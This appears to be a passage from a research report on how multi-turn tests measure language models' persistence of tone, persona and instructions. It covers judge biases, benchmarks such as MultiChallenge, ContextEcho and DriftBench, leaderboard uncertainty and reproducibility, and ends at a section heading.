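LLM judges favour longer answers more than people do, according to the summary of earlier research in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026). *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025) warns that they may also mistake polite or emotional wording for quality. A judge with that bias could give a model a lower score for blunt replies even when the user had asked for them.

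Not every judge favours padding. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five judges on 50 pairs of replies in which the longer one added elaboration but no new facts. Claude slightly preferred the shorter reply. When the shorter reply was less complete, Claude chose the complete one 96% of the time, so it was not simply choosing short answers.

### Five scoring methods

| Method | How it works | Main weakness |
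|---|---|---|
| Surface counts | A program counts features such as cheerful words or exclamation marks | The counts change with the topic |
| Trained classifier | A model trained on labelled examples assigns each reply to a category | It knows only its own categories and may miss differences of degree |
| Rubric judge | A language model scores each reply against a written description | Length, politeness and the wording of the rubric can affect the score |
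| Pairwise comparison | A judge or a person picks the better of two replies | The result doesn't show whether either reply was good enough |
| Human ratings | People score each reply | Ratings are expensive, and people disagree |

Rubric judges are the most common choice for measuring tone in long text conversations. In *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025), a judge scored dialogue replies from 1 to 5, and one of the researchers also scored 50 of them. The two scores were identical for only 64% of those replies but within one point of each other for 94%. A judge like this can detect a fall from 5 to 2, but a half-point change in a single conversation means little.

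Pairwise comparison also requires deciding whose taste counts. Kotalawala and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 choose between formal and casual versions of the same text on behalf of five imaginary readers, such as one who values efficiency and one who values empathy. On average, two of these readers disagreed on 53% of the pairs. A single "better" label for each pair would have hidden that disagreement.

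Human ratings are the natural standard for tone, but people have biases too. In the speech dialogues of *MTalk-Bench* (2025), human raters preferred longer responses, although less strongly than model judges did (12.9% against 17.3%). Collecting several ratings of each reply is one way to handle disagreement. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) does this for more than 30,000 human-written turns, with multiple labels for qualities such as consistency of style.

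### A warm but brief email

Suppose the user asks for a thank-you email to Dr Osei that is warm but brief. One model writes:

> Dear Dr Osei, thank you so much for your wonderful talk. We were delighted to have you, and everyone here loved it. I hope you had a lovely journey home. We would be thrilled to host you again.

Another model writes:

> Dear Dr Osei, thank you for your talk. Two of my students have already changed their projects because of it.

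A program that counts warm words finds six in the longer email ("thank", "wonderful", "delighted", "loved", "lovely" and "thrilled") and one in the shorter. The longer email still scores higher after adjusting for length, with about 16 warm words per 100 compared with 5. A rubric judge might reasonably give both emails 4 out of 5 for warmth, because the remark about the students is personal, but prefer the shorter one overall, giving it 5 for brevity and the longer one 2.

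A judge asked which email is better overall could choose the long one only because the judge is biased toward length. Averaging the two scores is also risky. An email with 5 for warmth and 1 for brevity would get the same average as one with 3 for each, although the first fails half of the request. It is safer to set a minimum score for each quality and to replace "brief" with a word limit that a checker can enforce, so that only warmth needs a judge.

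A judge's preference for longer replies can matter in practice, because users often complain that replies are too long, and Hong and colleagues found that newer models often fail to fix the problem.

### Requested tones over many turns

Research on persona drift, a change in the character or manner a model presents, began with short conversations. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024), two copies of a chatbot talked to each other for eight rounds. Each copy had its own system message, such as an instruction to reply in French or to respond with lots of joy. The researchers asked test questions in copies of the conversation and scored the answers with short programs. Across 200 conversations, Llama 2 70B gradually followed its own instruction less and began to follow its partner's. The model is now very old, and most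 of the 100 instructions had nothing to do with tone.

Luz de Araujo and colleagues extended the conversations to more than 100 rounds and tested seven models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash. A system message assigned each model one of eight fictional characters, such as the vain hunter Gaston or the computer HAL 9000. The user interviewed the character in half of the conversations and asked for ordinary help, such as recipes and travel plans, in the other half.

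The judge's style scores fell in both kinds of conversation, and fell further when the user wanted help with tasks. The drop was smaller for larger models, but even the largest model's scores fell. A full context window can't explain the drop, because every conversation was well within the model's limit.

The models drifted towards their ordinary manner rather than becoming erratic. The researchers used a program to find patterns of words that distinguished a model's replies in character from its replies without a character. By the end of the conversations, the program found 41% fewer such patterns. This supports the judge's scores without relying on anyone's opinion of how Gaston should sound. But the style rubric covered the character's personality and values as well as tone, so a reply could lose points for being modest, not only for sounding polite.

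*The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) comes closer to testing tone alone. It prompted GPT, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.5 Flash to be sarcastic or cold, then followed them for 100 turns. The sarcastic models became less hostile. For GPT and DeepSeek, harm scores fell by about 1.9 points, and scores for negative emotion and inappropriate communication fell by 2.8 to 3.0 points. Gemini stayed sarcastic the longest. All three models became warmer after being prompted to be cold.

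Sarcastic and cold tones both became friendlier, which suggests that the models were returning to their default tone. If so, a request for a warm tone may appear to last only because the model is warm anyway. A good test should ask for a tone that the model wouldn't adopt unprompted, just as SEQUOR uses only constraints that models tend to break by default.

Other tests of tone cover only part of the problem. Sirdeshmukh and colleagues put requests for a neutral or formal tone in the same MultiChallenge category as rules about format and grammar, so the category's score doesn't measure tone separately. *Memory Inception* (2026) places a long history in the opposite style before each of 204 dialogues, which tests whether a model can resist bad examples. *Controlling Chat Style in Language Models via Single-Direction Editing* (2026) fills the context window, so a model may lose the tone late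 in that test because the instruction is no longer in the context.

Conversations of 100 rounds are also rare. Luz de Araujo and colleagues note that theirs are longer than 99.99% of those in WildChat, a large collection of real chats. Their results matter more for long-running companions and tutors than for short sessions, such as asking for three drafts of an email.

### ContextEcho

Coding agents can run for hundreds of turns. Ding and colleagues' ContextEcho benchmark uses 57 real sessions with Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI, ranging from 28 to 2,484 user messages. It measures drift from a model's default manner, not from a tone the user requested.

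The 25 probes cover the model's identity, experiences, preferences, relationship with the user and feelings about coding. They include "Are we friends?" and "Do you ever get tired?" The main results use the five probes about coding, such as one asking what kind of code the model finds most beautiful. An answer that disclaims personal preferences scores 3, and one that names a favourite without hedging scores 0.

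After text from one long coding session, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower than after meaningless filler of the same length. The gap ranged from −0.15 to 0.83 for the 22 models tested at all 12 points in the session. As a check, Ding and colleagues asked simple factual questions, such as the capital of France. The gap on these questions was zero for 21 of 22 models, so the coding session had changed the models' statements about themselves and not their answers in general.

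Drift often began early. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a gap of 0.68 after a single message from the session. Sonnet 4.6 had almost no gap after five messages but also reached 0.68 after 25. Early drift differs from the slow fading in the role-play conversations, perhaps because the role-play models stopped following an instruction, while these models copied a new manner from the session.

Ding and colleagues also used scores that don't need a judge. One program measured features of the answers, including hedging phrases, expressive words, dashes and length, and its measurements showed the same broad shift as the judge's scores. Another test asked for a single command with no introduction or formatting, which a program can check. The table shows results for four Claude models. The judge's scores and length ratios are from the main session, and the compliance figures combine three sessions.

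| Model | Judge's score after filler | Judge's score after the session | Fall in format compliance | Length of commands compared with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 2.23 | 1.40 | 52.9 points | 2.3 times |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 2.38 | 1.67 | 20.3 points | 6.8 times |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 1.47 | 0.83 | 37.9 points | 7.5 times |
| Opus 4.1 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 17.5 points | 7.9 times |

Which model looks most stable depends on the measure. According to the judge, Haiku drifted most and Opus 4.1 did not drift at all, but the order is exactly reversed for length. A small gap also doesn't necessarily mean a model is stable. Opus 4.1 scored only 0.88 after filler, so it was already talking freely about its preferences and had little of the standard assistant manner to lose.

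The choice of judge also matters when the effect is small. Across all 57 sessions, Claude Sonnet 5 had an average gap of 0.17 according to the main judge. Five judges gave averages from −0.12 to 0.17, so they disagreed on whether the model had become more or less like a standard assistant. Much larger gaps are harder to dismiss, such as the 1.20 that the main judge found for Claude Opus 5 in September 2026. That month, the same judge found a gap of 0.16 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.01 for GPT-6.

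### The effect of one reminder

Ding and colleagues also tested whether an exchange of about 78 tokens could bring back the default manner. The exchange reminded the model that it was an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences, and gave an example of a bare command. They compared it with exchanges with the same structure on unrelated topics, such as converting units. The table shows average scores for Claude Sonnet 5 in ten sessions.

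| What the researchers added | Judge's score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.54 |
| An unrelated exchange (three versions) | 1.90 to 2.16 |
| The reminder with an example | 2.91 |
| The reminder's instructions twice, before the session and before the probe | 2.99 |

The unrelated exchanges helped too, so part of the benefit came from any short, orderly interruption. The reminder helped by about 0.9 points more than the unit conversions did, and its effect was still present 100 messages later. Repeating the session's original goal helped less, and the effect faded.

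However, the reminder did more than restore the earlier manner. It raised Sonnet 4.5 to 3.00, twice its score after filler, and Opus 4.1 from 0.88 after filler to 2.77. It also described almost exactly what the rubric rewards. For example, it included a statement that the model has no aesthetic preferences, which nearly supplies the answer to a question about beautiful code. The experiment is good evidence that a reminder can impose a manner for a long time, but weaker evidence about drift. It didn't test requested tones such as warmth or sarcasm.

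*The Assistant Axis* (2026) measured drift in models' activations, the numbers inside a model as it processes text, rather than in the manner of their replies. It found that conversations about coding were mostly stable while those about therapy and philosophy drifted, which seems to contradict ContextEcho. But activations and manner don't always change together. When Ding and colleagues pushed the activations of Qwen3-32B back towards the assistant pattern, the judge's scores did not recover.

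### ConvoDrift

A test of tone should keep the content the same, because otherwise a change of topic can look like a change of tone. Kotalawala and colleagues built ConvoDrift for this purpose. It contains 15,727 conversations in which a user asks for a short text, such as a business email or a tweet, and then requests five revisions. Two or three of these are meant to change the tone, and the others ask for something else, such as a shorter version. Each turn has one label for whether the user asked for a new tone and another for whether the reply became more formal, more casual or neither.

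The method mostly succeeded in changing the wording without changing the subject. On a scale where 1 means identical wording, consecutive replies scored 0.61 when the user hadn't asked for a new tone and 0.43 when the user had. A separate measure of meaning gave an average similarity of 0.85 between the first and last replies. The average was 0.91 for business emails but only 0.77 for quotes and good wishes, where the tone is a large part of the content. Measures like this can miss small but important changes, such as a different meeting date.

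ConvoDrift supplies data but does not measure how well models keep a tone or rank them by persistence. GPT-4.1 mini wrote the conversations and GPT-5 nano added the labels. Researchers could use the data to train or test a system that recognises tone. In a trial, a system based on Llama 3.1 8B predicted which of two versions a given type of reader would prefer with 65% accuracy, compared with about 50% for guessing.

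ConvoDrift also uses "drift" differently, to mean a change that the user requested. In one example, the user asks for a formal version of a tweet and gets it. The user then asks for a shorter version, and the reply brings back the hashtags and chatty phrasing of the first draft. A test of persistence should detect this unrequested loss of formal tone, but ConvoDrift labels the turn as having no drift. Anyone using ConvoDrift to study unwanted drift would have to rescore the replies.

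### Speaking style

Voice models raise separate problems because they can say the right words in the wrong voice. The results below measure how models sound, so they are not evidence about tone in text.

*Style Amnesia* (Lin, Chiang and Lee, 2025) tested five voice models on ten speaking styles, covering emotion, accent, volume and speed. The user asked for a style at the start and then talked with the model for four turns on one of 100 topics. Classifiers judged emotion and accent, and programs measured volume and speed.

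Lin and colleagues report the share of replies in the right style at the first turn, together with a degradation rate:

degradation = average over turns 2 to 4 of max(first-turn share − share at that turn, 0)

If a model starts at 80% and then scores 60%, 50% and 40%, its degradation is 30 percentage points. Because the formula ignores improvements, random variation alone can make the result slightly positive.

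No model kept every style. For anger and sadness, GPT-4o and Gemini Live lost between 13.7 and 26.7 points, while GPT-4o mini lost 34.7 points for anger and 65.3 for sadness. A comparison system that received the instruction again at every turn lost at most 3 points.

Gemini Live kept an Indian English accent well, but GPT-4o mini's score fell by almost 50 points. Most models could change their speaking speed at first but then drifted back. Speaking loudly was usually harder than speaking quietly, even in the first turn. Happy and neutral voices and North American accents held up best, probably because the models use them by default.

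A low degradation rate can also mean the model never managed the style. Qwen2.5-Omni lost only 3.7 points for anger because it rarely sounded angry. The models could often repeat the instruction when asked, even when they were failing to follow it, and asking them to recall it improved their later replies. They followed the instruction less well when it was in the system message than when the user gave it.

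*StyleBench* (Zhao, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can adjust the intensity of a speaking style. In each three-turn conversation, the model gives a neutral reply and is then asked twice to say the same words more intensely in one style, for example angrier each time or calmer each time. Programs measure speed, volume and pitch. Human raters judged emotion, because the usual classifier was often already more than 95% confident and couldn't register a further increase.

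In StyleBench, five of ten open models could follow a conversation well enough for Zhao and colleagues to test their style. Kimi-Audio made the requested emotional change in 62% of cases at the second turn but only 24% at the third, averaged over six emotions. The figures for GLM-4-Voice were 45% and 39%. The researchers explain that Kimi-Audio changed so much at the first request that it had little room to change further at the next. A test with only one request would have ranked Kimi-Audio clearly ahead, although GLM-4-Voice was better at changing gradually. StyleBench requests a new change at every turn, so it measures control of style, not whether a style lasts without a reminder.

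### Unwanted drift and fitting changes

If a user asks for playful replies and, ten turns later, writes that a parent has died, a considerate model drops the jokes. A simple test of persistence would count this as drift because the user didn't ask for the change, and it would give a better score to a model that kept joking.

Some tests reward the wrong behaviour. Li and colleagues tested whether a model would follow an instruction to be joyful by asking it to describe its most disappointing experience and measuring how positive its words were. The question was meant to tempt the model to break the instruction, but a sincere answer would contain negative words. *LikeBench* (2025) instead scores how well a model matches the user's manner. If a user writes "lmao" about a comedy film, a stiff reply gets a low score. A model that changes its tone with the user's mood could do well on LikeBench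 and badly on a test of whether it keeps a requested tone.

A model's tone can also change because of a new instruction. In *Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025), models first receive a request for a formal academic tone, and the user then asks for increasingly conversational text with personal anecdotes. If the user has the authority to change the tone, a model that becomes less formal is following instructions. Dongre and colleagues measured how far each model's word probabilities were from GPT-4.1's and found that the difference levelled off over eight turns. That measure can't distinguish a model that has forgotten the formal tone from one that has accepted the new request, and part of the difference exists because the models themselves differ.

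A better test would send the same message in a short session and a long one, both of which open with the same request for a playful tone:

unwanted drift = playfulness in the short session − playfulness in the long session

If the jokes disappear from both replies to the bad news, the model is responding to the news. If they disappear only in the long session, the more likely cause is the length or content of the conversation. Luz de Araujo and colleagues made a similar comparison by asking models the same test questions after conversations of different lengths.

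The comparison only shows whether the session changed the model's tone. A model that joked about the death both times would get a perfect score, so people still have to judge whether the reply suits the situation. They also have to decide which tone the model should use afterwards. If the user asks about train times the next day, some people would want the playful tone back and others would find it jarring, so a benchmark that accepts only one of those tones would measure its designer's taste.

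## Can these tests rank models?

Session tests can separate strong models from weak ones, but they rarely justify an exact order among models with similar scores. A different judge, output limit or reasoning setting can change a model's score by more than the gap between it and the next model. MultiChallenge is the best case to examine, because its public leaderboard now covers almost two years of models.

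### MultiChallenge

MultiChallenge has 273 tests. Each is a fixed conversation history of up to ten turns, five on average, that ends with a new message from the user. The tested model writes one reply, which passes or fails. Sirdeshmukh and colleagues divided the tests into four categories.

| Category | Tests | What the reply has to do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction retention | 69 | Follow an instruction from the first turn | Leave out films with certain age ratings |
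| Inference memory | 113 | Use a detail that the user mentioned earlier | Suggest desserts without nuts for someone with an allergy |
| Versioned editing | 41 | Revise the right version of a text | Return to a schedule as it was before a particular change |
| Self-coherence | 50 | Stay consistent with earlier replies when the user contradicts them | Point out that the user still has to register an e-reader |

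Only a quarter of the tests directly measure whether a model keeps following an instruction. In those tests, the user says at the start that the instruction applies to the whole conversation and never changes it, so these tests don't measure relapse.

For each test, a person wrote a yes-or-no question that a judge can answer from the final reply alone, such as whether any of the desserts contains nuts. With these questions, the judge agreed with human raters about 94% of the time. When it was given the full conversation and general criteria instead, it agreed only about 37% of the time. The 94% is less impressive than it looks, because the raters failed about 77% of the replies, so a judge that failed every reply would have agreed with them that often.

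The original paper's overall score is the plain average of the four category scores, so one editing test counts almost three times as much as one memory test.

### Scores since January 2025

Human graders scored the first results. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first with 41.4% and OpenAI's o1-preview second with 37.2%, while the other four models scored 20% or less. Later scores come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) and from the leaderboard of Scale Labs, part of the company that built the benchmark.

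| Date | Leading score | Grader |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 41.4% | People |
| August 2025 | GPT-5, 69.6% | o3-mini, in OpenAI's own test |
| March 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro, 65.7% | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| April 2026 | Muse Spark, 75.5% | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| October 2026 | GPT-6.1 Sol, 82.0% | Gemini 2.5 Pro, unless Scale had changed it again |

The best score has roughly doubled, but the table mixes different graders and versions of the test. The apparent decline between August 2025 and March 2026 is an example, since GPT-5 scored 69.6% in OpenAI's test and 63.2% in Scale's. The two companies may also have run GPT-5 with different amounts of reasoning.

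Some of the rise could come from training on the test. Sirdeshmukh and colleagues published the conversations, so developers may have included them in training data, deliberately or by accident. The scores can't show whether this happened.

*MultiChallenge Update* (Gupta and Siegel, 2026) reports that in early 2026 Scale replaced the judge with Gemini 2.5 Pro and revised 54 tests that were ambiguous or had more than one reasonable answer. The judge's agreement with human raters rose by more than five percentage points. If agreement had still been 94% before the changes, the new judge would agree with people at least 99% of the time. More likely, the old judge had become less accurate on newer models' replies.

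Versioned editing was the hardest category. Models averaged about 38.5% on it, and the best scored 57.5%. By comparison, Gemini 3 Pro scored 82.0% on inference memory. The low editing scores matter for anyone who revises a document over several turns, as in the Osei conversation. But the category has only 41 tests, so the best score has a margin of error of about 15 points.

Gupta and Siegel noticed that the top three models scored within 2.5 points of each other and wondered whether it might be hard to score above 66% with current methods. By April, three newer models had passed that score.

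### Ties on the leaderboard

Scale counts one model as clearly better than another if the lower end of its 95% interval is above the upper end of the other's. A model's rank is one plus the number of models that are clearly better than it. In February 2026, four models with scores from 62.4% to 65.7% shared first place on Sirdeshmukh and colleagues' leaderboard.

The three leading models in October were GPT-6.1 Sol (82.0 ± 4.2), Gemini 4 Argon (78.7 ± 5.3) and Muse Spark (75.5 ± 4.1). Their intervals all overlap, so under the same rule the three would tie for first. The gap between the top two equals about nine tests.

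Under this rule, a wide interval can improve a model's rank. On the April version of Sirdeshmukh and colleagues' leaderboard, GPT-5 mini ranked fifth with 59.0 ± 4.1, while Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite ranked seventh with 60.6 ± 0.4.

An interval of ±0.4 is also too narrow for a model's score on other conversations. For a score near 60% on 273 tests, the choice of tests alone gives a margin of error of about ±6 points. The narrow intervals probably show how much the score varied when Scale repeated the same tests.

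### Two graders for MultiChallenge

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* gives scores for eight models under two graders. OpenAI had found that GPT-4o, then the default grader, often misgraded replies. The reasoning model o3-mini was more accurate on the samples OpenAI inspected.

| Model | Graded by GPT-4o | Graded by o3-mini | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 44.9% | 52.9% | +8.0 |
| GPT-4.5 | 43.8% | 50.1% | +6.3 |
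| o3-mini | 39.9% | 50.2% | +10.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 38.3% | 46.2% | +7.9 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 35.8% | 42.2% | +6.4 |
| GPT-4o | 27.8% | 39.9% | +12.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 20.3% | 25.6% | +5.3 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 15.0% | 31.1% | +16.1 |

Every score rose, but by different amounts. GPT-4.1 nano went from 5.3 points behind GPT-4o mini to 5.5 points ahead. OpenAI announced that GPT-4.1 beat GPT-4o by 10.5 points, but the lead was only 6.3 points with the grader that OpenAI considered more accurate. When o3-mini graded its own replies, its score rose by more than GPT-4.5's. Two other models gained even more, so this is not good evidence that o3-mini favoured its own replies.

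Large differences between models are more stable. Five models appear both in OpenAI's later results, graded by o3-mini, and on Scale's 2026 leaderboard, graded by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The order is the same in both: GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.1. The gaps differ, however, with o4-mini 2.9 points behind o3 in OpenAI's results and 11.7 points behind in Scale's.

### Two judges for DriftBench

Kruthof's DriftBench tests whether models keep to a research brief while a user asks for improvements. Kruthof had Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each score the same 1,057 runs from 0 to 4 for how well the final proposal respected the brief's constraints. GPT-5.4's scores were 0.535 points lower on average.

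The judges gave similar estimates of how much pressure lowers scores. The average fell from 3.77 for single replies to 3.45 under pressure according to Opus, and from 3.24 to 2.90 according to GPT-5.4. Subtracting one average from the other cancels out a judge's strictness if the judge is equally strict in both conditions.

It does not cancel out in the knows-but-violates rate, which counts every score below 4. Under pressure, 84.5% of scores were 3 or 4, so a slightly stricter judge turns many passes into failures. The table shows this rate under each judge. The last column shows how much higher Opus scored the same model's runs on average, including single replies.

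| Model | Rate according to Opus 4.6 | Rate according to GPT-5.4 | Gap in average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.9% | 42.1% | 0.35 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15.8% | 68.4% | 0.50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.0% | 80.3% | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-235B | 55.4% | 95.9% | 0.73 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.0% | 98.7% | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 76.3% | 96.1% | 0.51 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.4% | 96.1% | 0.27 |

Both judges put GPT-5.4 first, but Opus put Llama last and GPT-5.4 put Sonnet last. Sonnet's last place means little by itself, because it failed 75 of 76 runs and Llama failed 73. The judges disagree much more about scores below 3, which indicate clear violations. GPT-5.4 gave such scores to 57.9% of Sonnet's pressure runs and 47.4% of Llama's, while Opus gave them to 2.6% and 26.3%, respectively.

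An earlier version of Kruthof's paper called Sonnet the worst model, but Kruthof has since withdrawn that claim. To prevent models from judging themselves, that version used GPT-5.4 to judge Sonnet, while Opus judged all the other models. GPT-5.4 was the stricter judge, and it judged only Sonnet.

Using one judge for every model solves that problem but brings back the risk of favouritism. Opus scored Sonnet, which has the same developer, 0.81 points higher than GPT-5.4 did, and scored the other six models 0.49 points higher on average. Opus may favour Claude models, or GPT-5.4 may score them too low. The two judges may also interpret Sonnet's handling of constraints differently. GPT-5.4's first place is more secure because Opus, which comes from a rival developer, also ranked it first.

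The wording of a judge's instructions can affect scores as much as the choice of judge. In a check on five of the models, Kruthof told a judge to be sceptical, and it scored 87.0% of the knows-but-violates cases below 3, compared with 8.9% for Opus with the standard instructions.

### Human ratings of DriftBench proposals

Four people, including Kruthof, rated 110 proposals without knowing which model had written them or under which condition. Each proposal had three raters. They found a clear violation in 30 of the 109 proposals that Kruthof analysed. Automatic scoring, in which GPT-5.4 judged Sonnet and Opus judged the other models, flagged only five of those 30 and wrongly flagged two of the other 79.

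The automatic judging was also too lenient on individual constraints. A judge that checked constraints one by one marked none of 486 as violated, while people marked 27 of the same 486. One reason may be that the judge's input included the models' favourable self-checklists, which Kruthof removed from the versions that people rated.

Human raters also found a larger effect of pressure than the judge did. Their average score was 1.11 points lower for proposals written under pressure than for single replies, while the judge's was 0.42 points lower on the same proposals. This supports the finding that pressure lowers adherence, but it doesn't show which model is worst, because the sample has only about 16 proposals per model and the raters differed greatly in strictness. Individual raters marked from 15 to 86 violations in sets of 55 proposals.

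### Unequal test conditions

Even a perfect judge can't make a comparison fair if the test is harder for some models than for others. Sirdeshmukh and colleagues selected MultiChallenge's conversations using the failures of six models, which made the test harder for those six. With the automatic grader, Llama 3.1 405B, one of the six, scored 16.5%. Llama 3.2 3B, which was not among them and has less than a hundredth as many parameters, scored 16.9%.

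GPT-4o may show the same effect. The August 2024 version, also one of the six, scored 12.9%, while the November version scored 27.8% in OpenAI's test with the default grader. Part of that gap could be real improvement. Sirdeshmukh and colleagues argue that comparisons between later models are still fair. That seems reasonable for unrelated models, but a later model from one of the six families may still have some of the failures the selection targeted.

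RefuteBench 2.0's simulated critic generates corrections live, so different models receive different ones. To allow comparison, Yan and colleagues chose the subject of each objection (style, word usage or phrase usage) in the same way for every model and told the critic to use the same manner with all of them.

These controls don't ensure that the corrections are equally difficult. The critic's correction must require something that the draft doesn't already do, so a good draft may lead to a stranger correction than a poor one. Llama 3.1 70B was both the critic and one of the tested models, which could have helped or hurt its score.

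The choice of simulated user can also affect some models' scores more than others. On the retail tasks in τ-bench, replacing GPT-4o with GPT-4.1 as the simulated customer raised GPT-4.1's score from 68.0% to 73.6% and GPT-4.1 mini's from 55.8% to 65.4%. GPT-4.1 nano's score rose only from 22.6% to 23.5%. OpenAI considers the higher scores more accurate because GPT-4.1 is better at following the instructions for playing the customer.

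Output limits can cut replies short. In DriftBench, Sonnet 4.6 reached the limit of 4,096 tokens at least once in 221 of 304 runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 48 of 303 runs, and no other model reached it. When Kruthof ran Sonnet again with a higher limit, its rate according to Opus was 65.8% instead of 75.0%. That difference could be due to chance, and Sonnet would rank between Qwen3-235B and Flash-Lite at either rate.

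The length limit had a greater effect on the ranking. It cut off Gemini 3.1 Pro's restatements of the rules, so some of its failures did not count as cases where the model knew the rules. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, Gemini then ranked second with a rate of 53.9%. With complete restatements, it ranked third with a rate of 80.3%.

Reasoning settings can affect a score more than the choice of model. On the April leaderboard, GPT-5.1 scored 63.4% with extended reasoning and 51.2% without. Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with extended reasoning, scoring 37.2% at the setting called "thinking-max" and 56.0% without it. The leaderboard gives no reason for that drop. A buyer who looked only at the lower figure would place Opus 4.6 next to Gemini 2.0 Flash, a much older model.

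### Averages that hide opposite strengths

The best model overall may not be the best for a particular user. The table shows the human-graded January 2025 scores for the two leading models.

| Category | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction retention | 58.6% | 34.3% |
| Inference memory | 37.3% | 41.5% |
| Versioned editing | 24.4% | 39.0% |
| Self-coherence | 45.5% | 34.1% |
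| Average | 41.4% | 37.2% |

Claude was clearly better at keeping an instruction from the first turn. Someone who mainly revised drafts might have preferred o1-preview, but its lead in editing came from only six tests and could be due to chance. If editing made up half of the total and the other categories split the rest equally, o1-preview would have come first, with 37.8% to Claude's 35.7%. No weighting is right for everyone, so a benchmark should publish the category scores along with the average.

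### A fair comparison

Suppose a tester wants to know which of two models is better at keeping corrections. A fair test would meet these conditions:

1. The tester chooses the sessions without using either model's failures to select them.
2. Both models get the same user messages and the same starting material. For the Osei email, the tester could give both models a draft that says "Mr Osei" and the correction to "Dr Osei", then let each write all the later drafts itself.
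3. The output limit is high enough that neither model reaches it, and the tester reports the reasoning setting.
4. Several judges each grade both models, and at least one judge comes from a developer with no model in the comparison. People grade a sample of each model's replies.
5. The tester reports each category separately.

The tester should then compare the models session by session. Let *n* be the number of sessions, *b* the number that only model A passes and *c* the number that only model B passes. The sessions that both pass or both fail don't affect the difference:

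paired difference = (b − c) / n

approximate 95% margin = 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

If model A passes 224 of 273 sessions and model B passes 215, their scores are about 82% and 79%, close to those of the top two models on the October leaderboard. How certain A's lead is depends on how often both models fail the same sessions.

| Only A passes | Only B passes | A's lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
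| 10 | 1 | 3.3 points | 0.9 to 5.6 |
| 19 | 10 | 3.3 points | −0.5 to 7.1 |
| 39 | 30 | 3.3 points | −2.7 to 9.2 |

A is clearly ahead only in the first row. If the tester treated the paired results as independent, the margin would be about 6.7 points in every row, and even the lead in the first row would look uncertain. Separate intervals like those on Scale's leaderboard don't show which row applies.

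The interval calculation should use sessions rather than turns, because one early mistake can affect many later replies in the same session. Counting the 50 scored replies in a 50-turn session as independent results would make the interval too narrow. Sessions can also be related to each other. DriftBench uses each brief many times, so Kruthof calculated the interval for the gap between judges by resampling whole briefs.

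A long leaderboard needs a stricter standard than a single comparison. The April list has 29 entries, so it has 406 pairs. If all 29 were equally good, about 20 pairs would still appear different at the usual 5% level. Scale's rule reduces this risk because requiring two intervals not to overlap is stricter than testing at the 5% level.

Using several judges can also show which parts of a ranking are reliable. In DriftBench, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Pro had lower knows-but-violates rates than the other four models under both judges, with no overlap between the two groups' intervals. The results therefore support dividing the models into two groups, but the order of the four weaker models depends on the judge.

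## Would the same test give the same result twice?

A session test with enough conversations should give roughly the same result twice, though the scores will rarely match exactly. A model can answer the same message in different ways, and a difference in one reply becomes part of the context for every later one. Companies also change or withdraw the models they host, so a published test may become impossible to repeat exactly.

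### Three kinds of repetition

Repeating a test can mean three different things.

| Kind of repetition | What stays the same | What is new | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerunning the files | The saved replies and the scoring rules | Only the calculation | Mistakes in scoring or analysis |
| Repeating the test | The model, the settings and the tasks | The replies | How much the score depends on chance |
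| Replicating the finding | The question under study | The conversations, and perhaps the models and researchers | Whether the result depended on one set of conversations |

Rerunning the analysis on existing files should be the easiest kind of repeat, but it requires the analysis scripts as well as the data. While answering reviewers' questions about DriftBench, Kruthof gave two odds ratios for how extra rules in a brief affected a model's failures, 0.90 and 1.23. An odds ratio of 1 means no effect. The original script was later lost, and a new one gave 1.10 and 0.88. Neither new value was clearly different from 1, so the conclusion that the number of rules made no detectable difference still held, but without the old script nobody can tell why the numbers changed.

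### How small differences grow

Repeating a test can change the score even when the model makes no random choices. In greedy decoding, a model always picks the most probable next token, so the same input should produce the same reply. *StateWise* used greedy decoding throughout, yet the untrained model's scores still differed by a few points between runs.

They attribute this to rounding. Their models calculated in bf16, a number format that keeps only two or three significant digits, so the order of additions can affect a total. If a computer rounds to this format after every step, then

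(256 + 1) + 1 = 256, but 256 + (1 + 1) = 258

because the format has no way to write 257. The order can depend on how many conversations the computer is processing together. The difference usually has no effect, but it can change the reply if two words are almost equally probable.

In a session, a word that differs between runs stays in the context for later turns. Suppose the first draft in the Osei conversation opens with "Dear Mr Osei" in one run and "Dear Dr Osei" in another. A simulated user corrects only the "Mr" draft, so the user's messages differ from turn 2 onward. Even if the user's messages are fixed, the model has a different draft to copy from in each run.

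If two matching runs had a 10% chance of diverging at each turn, they would have a 53% chance of still being identical after six turns, but only a 0.5% chance after 50. Different wording doesn't always change the score, but it gives the model more ways to succeed in one run and fail in the other.

Because of this variation, *StateWise* compares versions of a model only within the same run, conversation by conversation. This makes comparisons within the study more reliable, but readers should still ignore a gap of a few points between one of its scores and another laboratory's.

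### The "lost in conversation" study

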